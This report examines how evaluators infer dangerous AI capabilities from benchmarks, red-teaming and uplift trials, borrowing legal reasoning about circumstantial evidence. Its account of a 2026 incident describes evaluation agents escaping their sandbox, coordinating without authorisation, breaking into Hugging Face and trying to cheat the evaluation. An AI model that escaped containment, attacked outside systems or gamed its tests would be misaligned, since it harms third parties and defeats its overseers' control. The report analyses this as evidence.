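# Inferring dangerous AI capabilities from indirect evidence

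## What it means to infer a dangerous capability from indirect evidence

Inferring a dangerous capability from indirect evidence means concluding that an artificial intelligence model could help someone cause severe harm, based on tests in which nobody is harmed. Companies that build the most advanced models do this before most major releases. They test the model on biology, chemistry and hacking, ask specialists to try to misuse it, and publish the results in a system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards released with the model. Several of these companies also set capability thresholds in their safety policies. These are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, so someone has to decide whether a new model has reached one. Governments and outside evaluators often face the same decision with less information.

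The difficult step is going from a test result to a conclusion about what a model can do. A model might outscore virologists on virology questions without being able to help a stranger make a pathogen, and no responsible laboratory would run the experiment that would settle whether it could.

### Capability, performance and propensity

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that, if used or misused, could cause severe harm. This definition could cover almost any skill, since forgers need to write and bombers need arithmetic. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, narrows it to a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger then depends as much on who has the model as on what the model can do. A model that clearly explains uranium enrichment brings an ordinary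 person hardly any closer to a bomb, because that person has no centrifuges. A state with reactors and trained staff might gain a good deal from the same model.

Evaluators need a threat model, an account of who would use the system, for what, and with which resources already in hand. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing language models, requires a threat model for any definition of a dangerous capability. Under its safety policy, OpenAI tracks a capability only where it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same assessment gave OpenAI 25 per cent for outside validation of its threat models, because an internal advisory group approves them. Whether a capability counts as dangerous therefore depends partly on a judgement the company makes before it runs a test.

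The version of the model being judged also matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the model without additional safeguards and focuses on "bottleneck" capabilities, those that most directly determine whether the harm can happen. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, anyone can download and retrain it. For such a model, the framework counts any capability a well-resourced group could extract by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

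A single answer does not establish whether a model has a capability. The model may fail a question because the wording was ambiguous or the scoring software misread its answer, and it may pass one by luck. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and a capability as a regularity across many similar items. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability P that a model solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. It classes a problem as out of reach if P is below a tiny bound ε, and as reliably solvable if P is above a floor δ, chosen to exclude lucky guesses.

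The threshold δ is harder to set for dangerous abilities than for ordinary ones. A model that writes working attack code once in a hundred tries would be useless as a programmer's assistant. But an attacker who can run each attempt automatically and see which one worked has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300 independent tries. The same success rate would be far less useful in a laboratory, where each check may take weeks.

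A capability also differs from a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, describes capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which providers of general-purpose models can sign, lists the two separately. It counts the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a capability, and the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways as a propensity. An obedient model with no harmful propensities is still dangerous if it can do what a malicious user asks. The boundary between the two is not always clear. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, while one careful philosophical account treats reliability as part of what a capability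 is.

### What a model would do if it tried

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They arrive at this account by asking what any adequate one must handle.

An account of capability must require reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every next word at random. Given enough runs, it would produce any answer, but nobody would say it can do much. The account must also separate competence from performance, because the same model does better or worse with different prompts, and its abilities presumably don't change with the phrasing. Finally, it must discount coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is not evidence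 that the model can add.

Their full definition, lightly reworded, runs as follows:

> A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the test queries for X when its output is best explained by its aiming at X.

Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software. "Trying" does not imply desire or will, and Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural check for it. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. A model that is really adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "what is 23 + 34?" is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". Evaluators then discard the outputs that fail the check, count successes among the rest, and repeat the exercise under several sets of conditions.

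The definition makes an ability easier to establish than to rule out, which matters for safety. One favourable set of conditions is enough to show that a model has it, but no finite number of tests could show that no such set exists.

The distinction between capability and propensity also explains how to interpret refusals. Developers train commercial models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models decline many harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often a model tries a task, without reducing its success when it does try, which is why clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. On this view, a refusal is evidence about propensity. To assess capability, evaluators have to get past refusals through elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance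 in a test.

Harding and Sharadin concede that their account has trouble with a model trained so thoroughly that it never tries a task under any prompt. The conditional might still be true of that model, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest a repair that counts only actions the model is at all likely to take. A more serious gap here is that their analysis covers what a model can do, while safety policies are largely about what people can do with it. "Inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using M" may be true even if M cannot create malware unaided. Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between these two kinds of ability to other work, so anyone who reasons from a test score to a threat also has to show how the model's abilities bear on what people can do with it.

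### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Courts have long inferred facts that no witness saw. The Ninth Circuit's *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, defines direct evidence as direct proof of a fact, such as testimony about what a witness personally saw, heard or did. Circumstantial evidence is proof of one or more facts from which the jury can find another. A person who wakes to a wet sidewalk may conclude that it rained in the night, but a garden hose left running would also explain the water. The instruction does not give either kind of evidence more weight. New Jersey Courts' *Direct and Circumstantial Evidence or Inferences* (1998) describes a chain of circumstances pointing to a fact, which is a useful image because an inference can take several steps.

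Circumstantial evidence varies in how many explanations it allows. In a case before the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, a defendant named Ramos objected that the trial judge had used snowdrifts to illustrate circumstantial evidence. Ramos argued that a lawn sprinkler could soak a raincoat and umbrella, but only a blizzard could explain snowdrifts, so the jury had heard an example that allowed only one inference. The government replied that a snow machine could also explain them. The court upheld the judge but agreed that rain, inferred from a wet raincoat and umbrella, was the better example.

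Direct evidence that an AI model has a dangerous capability is an observation of the model doing the thing in question. Circumstantial evidence bears on the conclusion only through at least one further inference. Evaluators can get close to direct evidence of hacking ability by letting a model attack a replica network in an isolated environment. Even this is risky. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped such an environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

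Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop or produce such weapons, and many countries make the same conduct a crime for individuals. If volunteers succeeded in making a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, the test would also create the hazard it was meant to assess. Harding and Sharadin list the synthesis of novel pathogens among the capabilities they call "benchmark-resistant", partly because it would be wrong to train a model that might have them. Evaluators can test each step separately, but this helps only to a limited extent because safe tests cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory. They therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe or cheap substitutes for the dangerous task.

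Evaluators mostly collect three kinds of evidence. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which shows evaluators the share of questions a model gets right. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, tests hazardous knowledge this way. The questions always differ somewhat from the situation that worries people, a difference that Harding and Sharadin call an operationalisation gap.

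Red-team findings come from people who play the attacker and try to draw harmful output from the model. A finding shows that the model produced such output at least once, under some prompt. This is good evidence that some conditions lead to harmful output, but poor evidence of how common those conditions are. It also doesn't establish the limit of what the model could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

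In a behavioural test, evaluators stage a situation and record what the model does, such as whether it stays within its instructions or reports its own mistakes. Meta's researchers tested honesty this way, looking for answers that contradicted what the model had learned. Such tests mostly give evidence of propensity, but they also give evidence of capability when the behaviour takes skill, such as successfully hiding an error.

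### From a test score to a conclusion

A generalisation of the form "usually, if this then that" connects any of these observations to a claim about danger. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called it a warrant, and his 1958 scheme shows where it fits in an argument. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, sets out the scheme's six elements. The table applies them to an example in which a model beats experts on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

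| Element | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | States the facts at hand | The model outscored experts on the written test |
| Warrant | Licenses the step to the claim | A system that outscores experts on such questions can usually give useful help at the bench |
| Backing | Justifies the warrant | Among people, written troubleshooting scores go with practical skill |
| Qualifier | Says how firmly the claim follows | Presumably |
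| Claim | States the conclusion | This model can give useful help at the bench |
| Rebuttal | Names exceptions to the warrant | Unless the model had seen the answers beforehand |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reports a result like the one in the first row. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40 per cent on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. Human scores vary by test, however. Human experts scored 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, for which *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results. A claim that a model is "better than experts" therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions the experts answered and how well they did.

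The backing is the weakest row in the table because it rests on what we know about people, who usually gain book knowledge and bench skill through the same training. A language model gains book knowledge without any practice in a lab.

The conclusion still follows, but only presumptively. The inference is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable but new information can overturn it without proving any premise false. Unlike a deductive conclusion, which still follows when premises are added, a defeasible conclusion may not. Sartor's *Argumentation in AI and law* gives the example of a defendant who committed an offence with the required intent. A court will correctly conclude that punishment is due, but must withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the defendant acted in self-defence, even though the act and the intent have not changed.

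The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can do this. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. (The vocabulary is a trap. Toulmin's "rebuttal" is an exception to the warrant, and Bench-Capon and colleagues relate it to Pollock's undercutters.)

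OpenAI's own card contains a rebutting defeater for the example. The company took 108 multiple-choice questions about common laboratory protocols and made them open-ended. Each question contains a published protocol with a serious error added and a description of the result at the bench, and the test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human baseline. The median expert scored 42 per cent and the experts' consensus answers scored 54 per cent, and every model scored below both.

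The virology score is still evidence that the model can give useful help, but the second result is evidence against it, and someone has to weigh the two. How much the second result weakens the case depends on how the claim is worded. It counts heavily against "this model troubleshoots as well as an expert", but much less against "this model can give useful help", since a novice may gain from an adviser who is worse than the median scientist. A trial in which novices with the model did no better at the bench than novices without it would be far stronger evidence against useful help.

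An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the virology questions and their answers had been in the model's training data. The score would then no longer support the claim that the model can help in a laboratory, though the discovery wouldn't be evidence against that claim. Harding and Sharadin cite a similar finding from 2023, that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning, so a high score on it showed little about reasoning.

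Many of the precautions in a good test are meant to answer undercutters in advance. OpenAI used questions that it describes as fully held out, blocked a list of websites when the models could browse, ran a classifier to flag cheating, and had people review every flagged case. If those precautions worked, the memorisation worry is itself defeated and the original inference stands again.

A developer who confuses the two kinds may think that showing an alarming score came from leaked answers is reassuring, when it only removes a reason for alarm. Reassuring results can be undermined in the same way. If the evaluators prompted the models badly on the open-ended protocol questions, the low scores reveal little about what the models can do, and the argument that the models don't give useful help loses its support.

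### Who has to show what

People making decisions cannot wait to see whether every possible defeater turns up, so they need rules for when to stop reasoning. Lawyers have three such rules, and participants in the AI debate borrow all of them.

A presumption is a conclusion that people accept until someone rebuts it. For example, a safety policy could treat any model with expert-level scores on the troubleshooting test as able to give useful help, until its developer shows otherwise.

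Whoever bears the burden of proof on a point must supply evidence for it or lose the point. If a critic worries that the answers leaked, the burden of proof determines whether the evaluators must show that the questions were new to the model or the critic must show that they were not.

The standard of proof is how strong the case must be before the decision-maker accepts the conclusion. Criminal courts require a stronger case than civil courts do, and logicians who model legal argument have defined several such standards exactly.

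People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about whether indirect evidence, such as the troubleshooting score, is ever enough to treat a model as dangerous when nobody has seen it do the dangerous thing, and if so, at what point. Some accept only a demonstration, meaning that somebody has watched the model, or people using it, do the dangerous thing or something very close to it. Others think indirect evidence can be enough if several independent pieces of it support the same conclusion. More cautious people would presume the capability once there are signs of it and leave the developer to rule it out. Still others would estimate a probability instead of answering yes or no, so that decision-makers can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong.

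## The view that only a demonstration settles the matter

People who take this view want to see the ability demonstrated in realistic conditions and will not call a model dangerous because of its test scores alone. Hardly anyone defends so strict a position. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) come close in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the published evidence on AI and biological weapons. They open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They argue that anyone who says AI raises the risk needs a sound account of how the harm would come about and a robust way of testing it, and they found both lacking.

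### The steps a test leaves out

Peppin and colleagues object mainly that the tests cover one early part of a long process. An attacker has to choose an idea, obtain the biological data, turn the data into a living organism, grow and test it, and disperse it. A chatbot that supplies information helps near the start, but the later steps take materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill people gain through practice and cannot easily write down.

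They also found little sign that models helped even with planning. In an early study, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the study did not compare the students with anyone using the ordinary internet. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made that comparison with 45 participants and OpenAI did so with 100, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Studies this small can easily miss a moderate effect, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested.

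The complaint about missing steps has held up better. NTI (2026), which convenes a working group of biological evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, states that none of the evaluations the group covers "directly measure biological risk". In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn companies' capability thresholds into shared numerical limits, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to support one for biology.

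Their model of a cyberattack makes the argument about missing steps precise. If an attack has K steps and all of them must work, its probability of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K,

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Take an invented attack with five steps and chances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. It succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If a model raises the first chance to 0.8, a test of that step alone will show a leap from 20 to 80 per cent, yet the whole attack will still fail 996 times in 1,000.

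The same arithmetic limits the argument, because the risk in this example has quadrupled. The later barriers keep the harm unlikely, but the model still adds to the risk unless one of them is impassable.

### What a high score may mean instead

A score can mislead even about the step it tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many models may have trained on the questions used to test them, and that benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in practice. In one study it cites, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself) wrote code that ran, but people had to do considerable work on it before a real project could use it.

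*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79 per cent scored safety as pass or fail, without accounting for severity. It also describes how a measurement gets further from what it is meant to measure when one proxy stands in for another. For example, halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm.

Developers have relied heavily on this kind of evidence. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's published biorisk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

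### The price of a false alarm

A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous will spend money on safeguards and restrict the model, and legitimate users will lose access. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows what that loss can involve. Hugging Face staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, they had to use open models because commercial ones refused to help. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. The restrictions in this case guarded against an ability the models really had, but restrictions based on a false alarm would hinder defenders just as much without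 reducing any risk.

Hamiel, who directs research at the security company Kudelski Security, also questions who gains from alarm. He observes that a company under financial pressure might welcome the publicity, though he does not claim that OpenAI staged the intrusion. If he is right, a developer's warning about its own model is less of an admission against interest than it appears. He calls the reaction to the incident "more hysterics than reality" and thinks the same of the earlier excitement over Anthropic's Mythos model. People who agree with him will presumably discount the next warning too.

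### What would count as a demonstration

In a staged end-to-end test, a model attempts a whole attack in a safe replica. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs these tests on simulated corporate networks, including one with a 32-step attack. By July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over such a network, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But a replica is easier to attack than a real company. *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line*, a summary of results on that attack, notes that nobody was defending the network and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Anterola and colleagues call the test the best public proxy available, but not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime.

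In biology, researchers demonstrate single steps or use harmless relatives of the dangerous agent. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* reports that SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, has checked AI-written protocols in real laboratories. CSIS describes work from 2026 in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of the designs and got 16 working viruses. The work required experts and extensive laboratory screening, so it did not show what a novice could do.

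An uplift trial directly measures a model's effect on novices by comparing people who have its help with people who do not. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot, people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex but common procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with the internet alone. The researchers reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical skill large enough for a novice to do the job competently. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for refusals, also calls for laboratory validation because of the gap between models' theoretical knowledge and practical results in the laboratory.

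### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A real incident would also count as a demonstration, and OpenAI unintentionally caused one in July 2026 while testing several models' hacking ability. It had reduced the safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

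OpenAI let in three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages without authorisation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Several of the usual objections to test scores don't apply to the incident. The agents broke into a working company's live systems, and no human directed the attack. They exploited previously unknown flaws, so leaked answers cannot explain their success. In *When the attacker is an AI agent*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar declared one debate closed: "AI can hack." Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that this was "no longer an academic topic".

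The scores from OpenAI's evaluation would not have shown the ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' results.

In its technical report, OpenAI draws the broad conclusion that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". "Hardened" is the company's own description, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check the report's claims.

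The break-in does not show what a single agent could do. Wijk and colleagues judged that, in its wider effort to cheat the evaluation, the group of agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. The incident also does not give a success rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the attackers pooled their work, so the break-in is best treated as one success by one large group.

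Hamiel argued that cost matters because attackers have budgets and will not spend a million dollars on a ten-thousand-dollar job. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents behind the incident had used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", which supports his point but does not show how much the attack cost. Hamiel also thought the attack was so noisy that an alert defender would notice it. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, so noise did not guarantee quick detection by everyone involved.

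The incident is also weak evidence of how much a human criminal would gain from the same models, because no human criminal took part. The agents ran without the protections OpenAI puts on its products. In a later test, the company found that agents' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the normal ChatGPT set-up, although the agents would still have the ability to do it.

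### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

The incident was unusually strong evidence. SecureBio's post *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers, which provides a way to compare the incident with other evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | SecureBio's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theoretical argument | Cheap, and enough to start the field, but will not convince a sceptic |
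| 2 | Evaluations | Imperfect, but the best evidence that is cheap, comparable and repeatable |
| 3 | Uplift trials in real laboratories | The most convincing evidence short of an incident, but slow and expensive |
| 4 | Incidents and near misses | The nearest thing to conclusive, at a catastrophic price |

SecureBio leaves "demos", such as a single transcript in which a model gives an alarming answer, out of the ranking. A transcript can prove that an ability exists or make a risk vivid to a minister, but SecureBio regards it as a way to present evidence from evaluations and trials, not a replacement for them. The demonstrations that Peppin and colleagues want are controlled experiments, which belong in the third tier.

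SecureBio accepts that good trials are better evidence than evaluations, but objects to making every decision wait for them. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on each new model, while a large enough trial costs millions. Researchers might manage one trial a year, and a new generation of models may appear two months after they finish. SecureBio considers only one of the trials so far, by the group Active Site, large enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) favours benchmarks partly because uplift studies and incident reports likewise concern particular models and soon go out of date.

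Trial results that show a model helped people stay informative for longer than results that show no help. As one reader commented under SecureBio's post, if a model gave people real help, its more capable successor presumably will too. A trial that finds no help does not show that the successor will also fail to help. It may not even show much about the model tested, since the wrong participants, task or duration could hide an effect.

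SecureBio proposes using a few good trials to calibrate many cheap tests. Researchers would record where participants failed despite a model's help, write benchmark tasks that reproduce those failures, and check whether newer models avoid them. If differences in scores tracked differences in people's success, researchers could use the scores in place of new trials. SecureBio concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is still poorly understood.

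### Waiting for proof

Peppin and colleagues say that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, and they do not ask anyone to wait for a disaster. But if no adequate trial exists and nobody can safely stage the whole attack, a decision-maker who insists on a demonstration can only wait for an incident. With a pandemic weapon, that means accepting the harm to learn that it was possible. Even an attack might not settle the question, because SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI this way to be nearly capable of an attack without it, so investigators would struggle to show that the model made the difference.

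The Hugging Face attack served as a warning, and the disclosed damage was limited. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, doubts that the next warning will be as clear. Cotra argues that future agents could hide their actions better and companies could downplay problems, so another such warning may not come in time.

Probably no one needed the incident to learn that the ability existed, either. Experts had warned of such attacks for years, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), but a warning about "one day" gives a decision-maker little to act on. Epoch AI points to more specific evidence. Several independent benchmarks had shown that leading models could find and exploit flaws in realistic systems, and outside testers had seen GPT-5.6 Sol discover unknown flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI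 made this case with hindsight, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but the results it cites came before the attack. A defender of the demand for a demonstration could fairly reply that finding real flaws in real software already is one, but then tests and demonstrations differ only in degree.

A demonstration also requires inference. The July attack is direct evidence that those agents, with reduced safeguards, could break into that company, but only circumstantial evidence that a criminal with a released model could break into a hospital or a bank. Drawing the second conclusion requires arguing that the targets, users and models are alike in the ways that matter, a problem OpenAI soon faced with its next model, Astra. Uplift trials have a similar limitation, since volunteers following a harmless protocol may differ from people who intend to kill.

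Hamiel responded to a demonstration by asking what it cost, how the model had found the flaw and what the test environment was like. These were reasonable questions, but a sceptic can always ask more unless he has said beforehand what evidence would satisfy him. A safety policy can set such a standard by defining its threshold as a completed outcome, such as an end-to-end attack, but this places the burden of proof on whoever suspects that a model has the capability.

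## The view that converging indirect evidence can be enough

People who take this view agree that no single test result proves a dangerous capability, but they think several imperfect results can prove it together. Juries sometimes convict a defendant of murder although nobody saw the killing, and the same reasoning could in principle establish that a model has a dangerous capability that nobody has seen it use. Epoch AI argued similarly when it said that earlier tests had already shown the ability behind the Hugging Face break-in. Whether such a case succeeds depends more on how the results fit together than on how many there are.

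### Ropes and chains

In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), the English judge Pollock told the jury that circumstantial evidence is like "a rope composed of several cords". One cord might be too weak to hold the weight, but three together could be strong enough. He rejected the comparison to a chain, which people often make and the New Jersey courts use, because a chain falls when any one link breaks.

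Most real cases combine two kinds of argument, the chain and the rope. The argument from a model's troubleshooting score to a novice's success in the lab is a chain. The score has to reflect knowledge, the knowledge has to produce good advice, and the novice has to be able to follow that advice. If any step fails, the argument fails. A rope consists of separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, so it can still support that conclusion if one of them fails.

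Hamer, in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction*, reports some simple figures that an Australian judge, Roden, used to show the difference. Take three independent facts, each 90 per cent likely to be true. If the conclusion needs all of them, its probability is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

so the chain is weaker than its weakest link. A fourth fact of the same kind brings the figure below 66 per cent. But if any one of the three facts would be enough alone, the conclusion fails only when all three are false, and its probability is

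1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999.

Each line of argument usually depends on several steps. If three independent lines each had four steps, each 90 per cent likely to hold, and any one line were enough for the conclusion, the chance that at least one line held would still be about 96 per cent.

Indirect evidence about AI rarely meets that condition, since no one test would settle the matter. A more modest version of the argument survives. Suppose that each of three tests gives a false alarm for one in ten of the models that lack the dangerous ability. If the tests go wrong independently, only one such model in 1,000 will set off all three. (This is not yet the probability that an alarming model lacks the ability, which also depends on how likely the ability was beforehand.)

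The distinction also affects how firmly each fact must be proved. In *Chamberlain*, a 1984 murder case, two judges of Australia's High Court said that a jury could infer guilt only from facts it accepted beyond reasonable doubt. Another judge, Deane, imagined two hundred alleged facts, each more likely than not to be true and any one of which would show guilt. He thought it would be absurd to make the jury disregard them all. Six years later the court heard *Shepherd*, a heroin case in which undercover police, accomplices and financial records all implicated the defendant. It limited the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt to facts that were indispensable links in the reasoning. Queensland Courts keep this distinction in a model direction for judges, last reviewed in March 2025.

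AI evaluators could sensibly adopt the same rule. A doubtful benchmark score can add something to a case, but a fact the whole case depends on needs firm proof. For example, evaluators need firm proof that the model they tested is the one the company will release.

### Wigmore's charts

It is not always obvious which facts are indispensable. In 1913 the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for working this out. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, believes Wigmore was the first person to study how people build networks of inferences. The method has four steps:

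1. Write a key list, which numbers every proposition in the argument, including the evidence, the final conclusion and everything in between.
2. For each step from one proposition to another, write down the generalisation that licenses it.
3. Draw a chart of the propositions, with lines running upwards from the evidence to the conclusion.
4. Search the chart for steps that do not follow, evidence it leaves out, and other explanations of the same facts.

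Wigmore wanted lawyers to do this before a trial, so that they would find the gaps before their opponents did.

In *A comparison of graphical methods*, Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024) tried a simplified version on part of the case of Meredith Kercher, a British student murdered in Perugia in 2007. An Italian court convicted Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito in 2009, and after several further rulings Italy's highest court cleared them in 2015. Prosecutors at the first trial claimed that a kitchen knife from Sollecito's flat was the murder weapon. Dawid and colleagues charted the evidence about that knife, leaving out the DNA results because experts at the appeal had judged them unreliable.

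Their key list has 49 entries. It separates a fact from a witness's statement of it, so "the knife is compatible with the major wound" is one entry and a doctor's testimony to that effect is another. When they drew the chart, they found nothing on the list that bore directly on whether this knife had killed Kercher, so they had to settle for asking whether it was consistent with her wounds. A "yes" would have proved little, since many other knives would have been too. Twenty of the 49 entries were irrelevant even to this narrower question.

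The chart also exposed an unstated assumption. A defence expert had testified that the weapon entered the larger wound at least two or three times, but nobody had explained why this mattered. It mattered only if it showed that the weapon was smaller than Sollecito's knife, so Dawid and colleagues added that proposition to the chart. Several experts said that Sollecito's knife, which was about 3 centimetres wide, was incompatible with the smaller wound, which was 1.5 centimetres long. That would rule out his knife altogether only if the killer or killers had used a single knife, which the chart listed as a separate proposition with its own evidence.

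A key list for the troubleshooting example might begin like this:

1. The model outscored experts on a written troubleshooting test.
2. The model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure from a written description.
3. A novice whose experiment has failed can describe it well enough for the model to find the fault.
4. The novice can carry out the correction.
5. The model can give a novice useful help at the bench.

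Only the first entry is evidence. The step from 1 to 2 relies on the generalisation that a model which outscores experts on unfamiliar questions can usually find such faults. The step from 2 to 5 also relies on entries 3 and 4, which are easy to miss because whoever wrote the test questions had already described each failure properly. The test score is not evidence for entry 3, which concerns what novices notice. An evaluator could fill this gap with little effort by asking novices to describe harmless experiments that failed, then checking whether the model can diagnose the failures from those descriptions.

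Some evidence bears on how strong a step in the argument is, so it belongs beside the chart's lines instead of on them. Schum calls this ancillary evidence. He and the statistician Jay Kadane charted 395 items from the case of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for the murder of a payroll guard. They classed 231 of the items as ancillary. One prosecution witness, Pelser, testified that he had looked out of a factory window and seen Sacco at the scene. A fellow worker testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting started. The fellow worker's testimony is ancillary because it strongly affects whether Pelser should be believed but isn't itself evidence of who shot the guard.

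Much of what makes a test of an AI model credible is ancillary in the same way. For example, OpenAI's checks for cheating on its virology questions are a reason to trust a model's score, but they are not themselves evidence that the model knows virology.

People who draw these charts for legal cases have an advantage that evaluators lack, because the law lists the points that must be proved. In a murder case, the prosecution must prove, among other things, that the defendant killed the victim and intended to. Schum knows of no other field with this advantage. A capability threshold may serve the same purpose as a criminal charge, but evaluators still have to decide, usually from a threat model, which points would prove that a model has crossed it. Two competent teams could choose different points and draw quite different charts from the same results.

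### Critical questions about a test score

Wigmore's method requires a new chart for every case, although many arguments have the same form. In *Argumentation Schemes*, Walton, Reed and Macagno collect sixty-five common forms, which they call argumentation schemes. Many are defeasible, and logic textbooks used to condemn some as fallacies, including argument from expert opinion, which courts could hardly function without.

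In his 1963 doctoral thesis, Arthur Hastings introduced the idea of attaching a set of critical questions to each argumentation scheme. If an argument fits a scheme and its premises are acceptable, its conclusion stands for the time being. An opponent can defeat the argument by asking an appropriate question that its proponent can't answer.

The following scheme for arguing from a test score to a capability uses Hastings's format, but it was written for this report and does not come from Walton and colleagues.

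A model that achieves score S on test T usually has capability C. Model M achieved score S on test T, so M presumably has C.

Its critical questions are:

1. Did the grader count only answers that were really right?
2. Did M produce the answers itself, without having seen them in training and without decisive human help?
3. What does C require that T leaves out?
4. What supports the generalisation, and does it hold for models as well as people?
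5. Does any other evidence suggest that M lacks C?
6. If other results also support the conclusion, could the same fault have produced them all?

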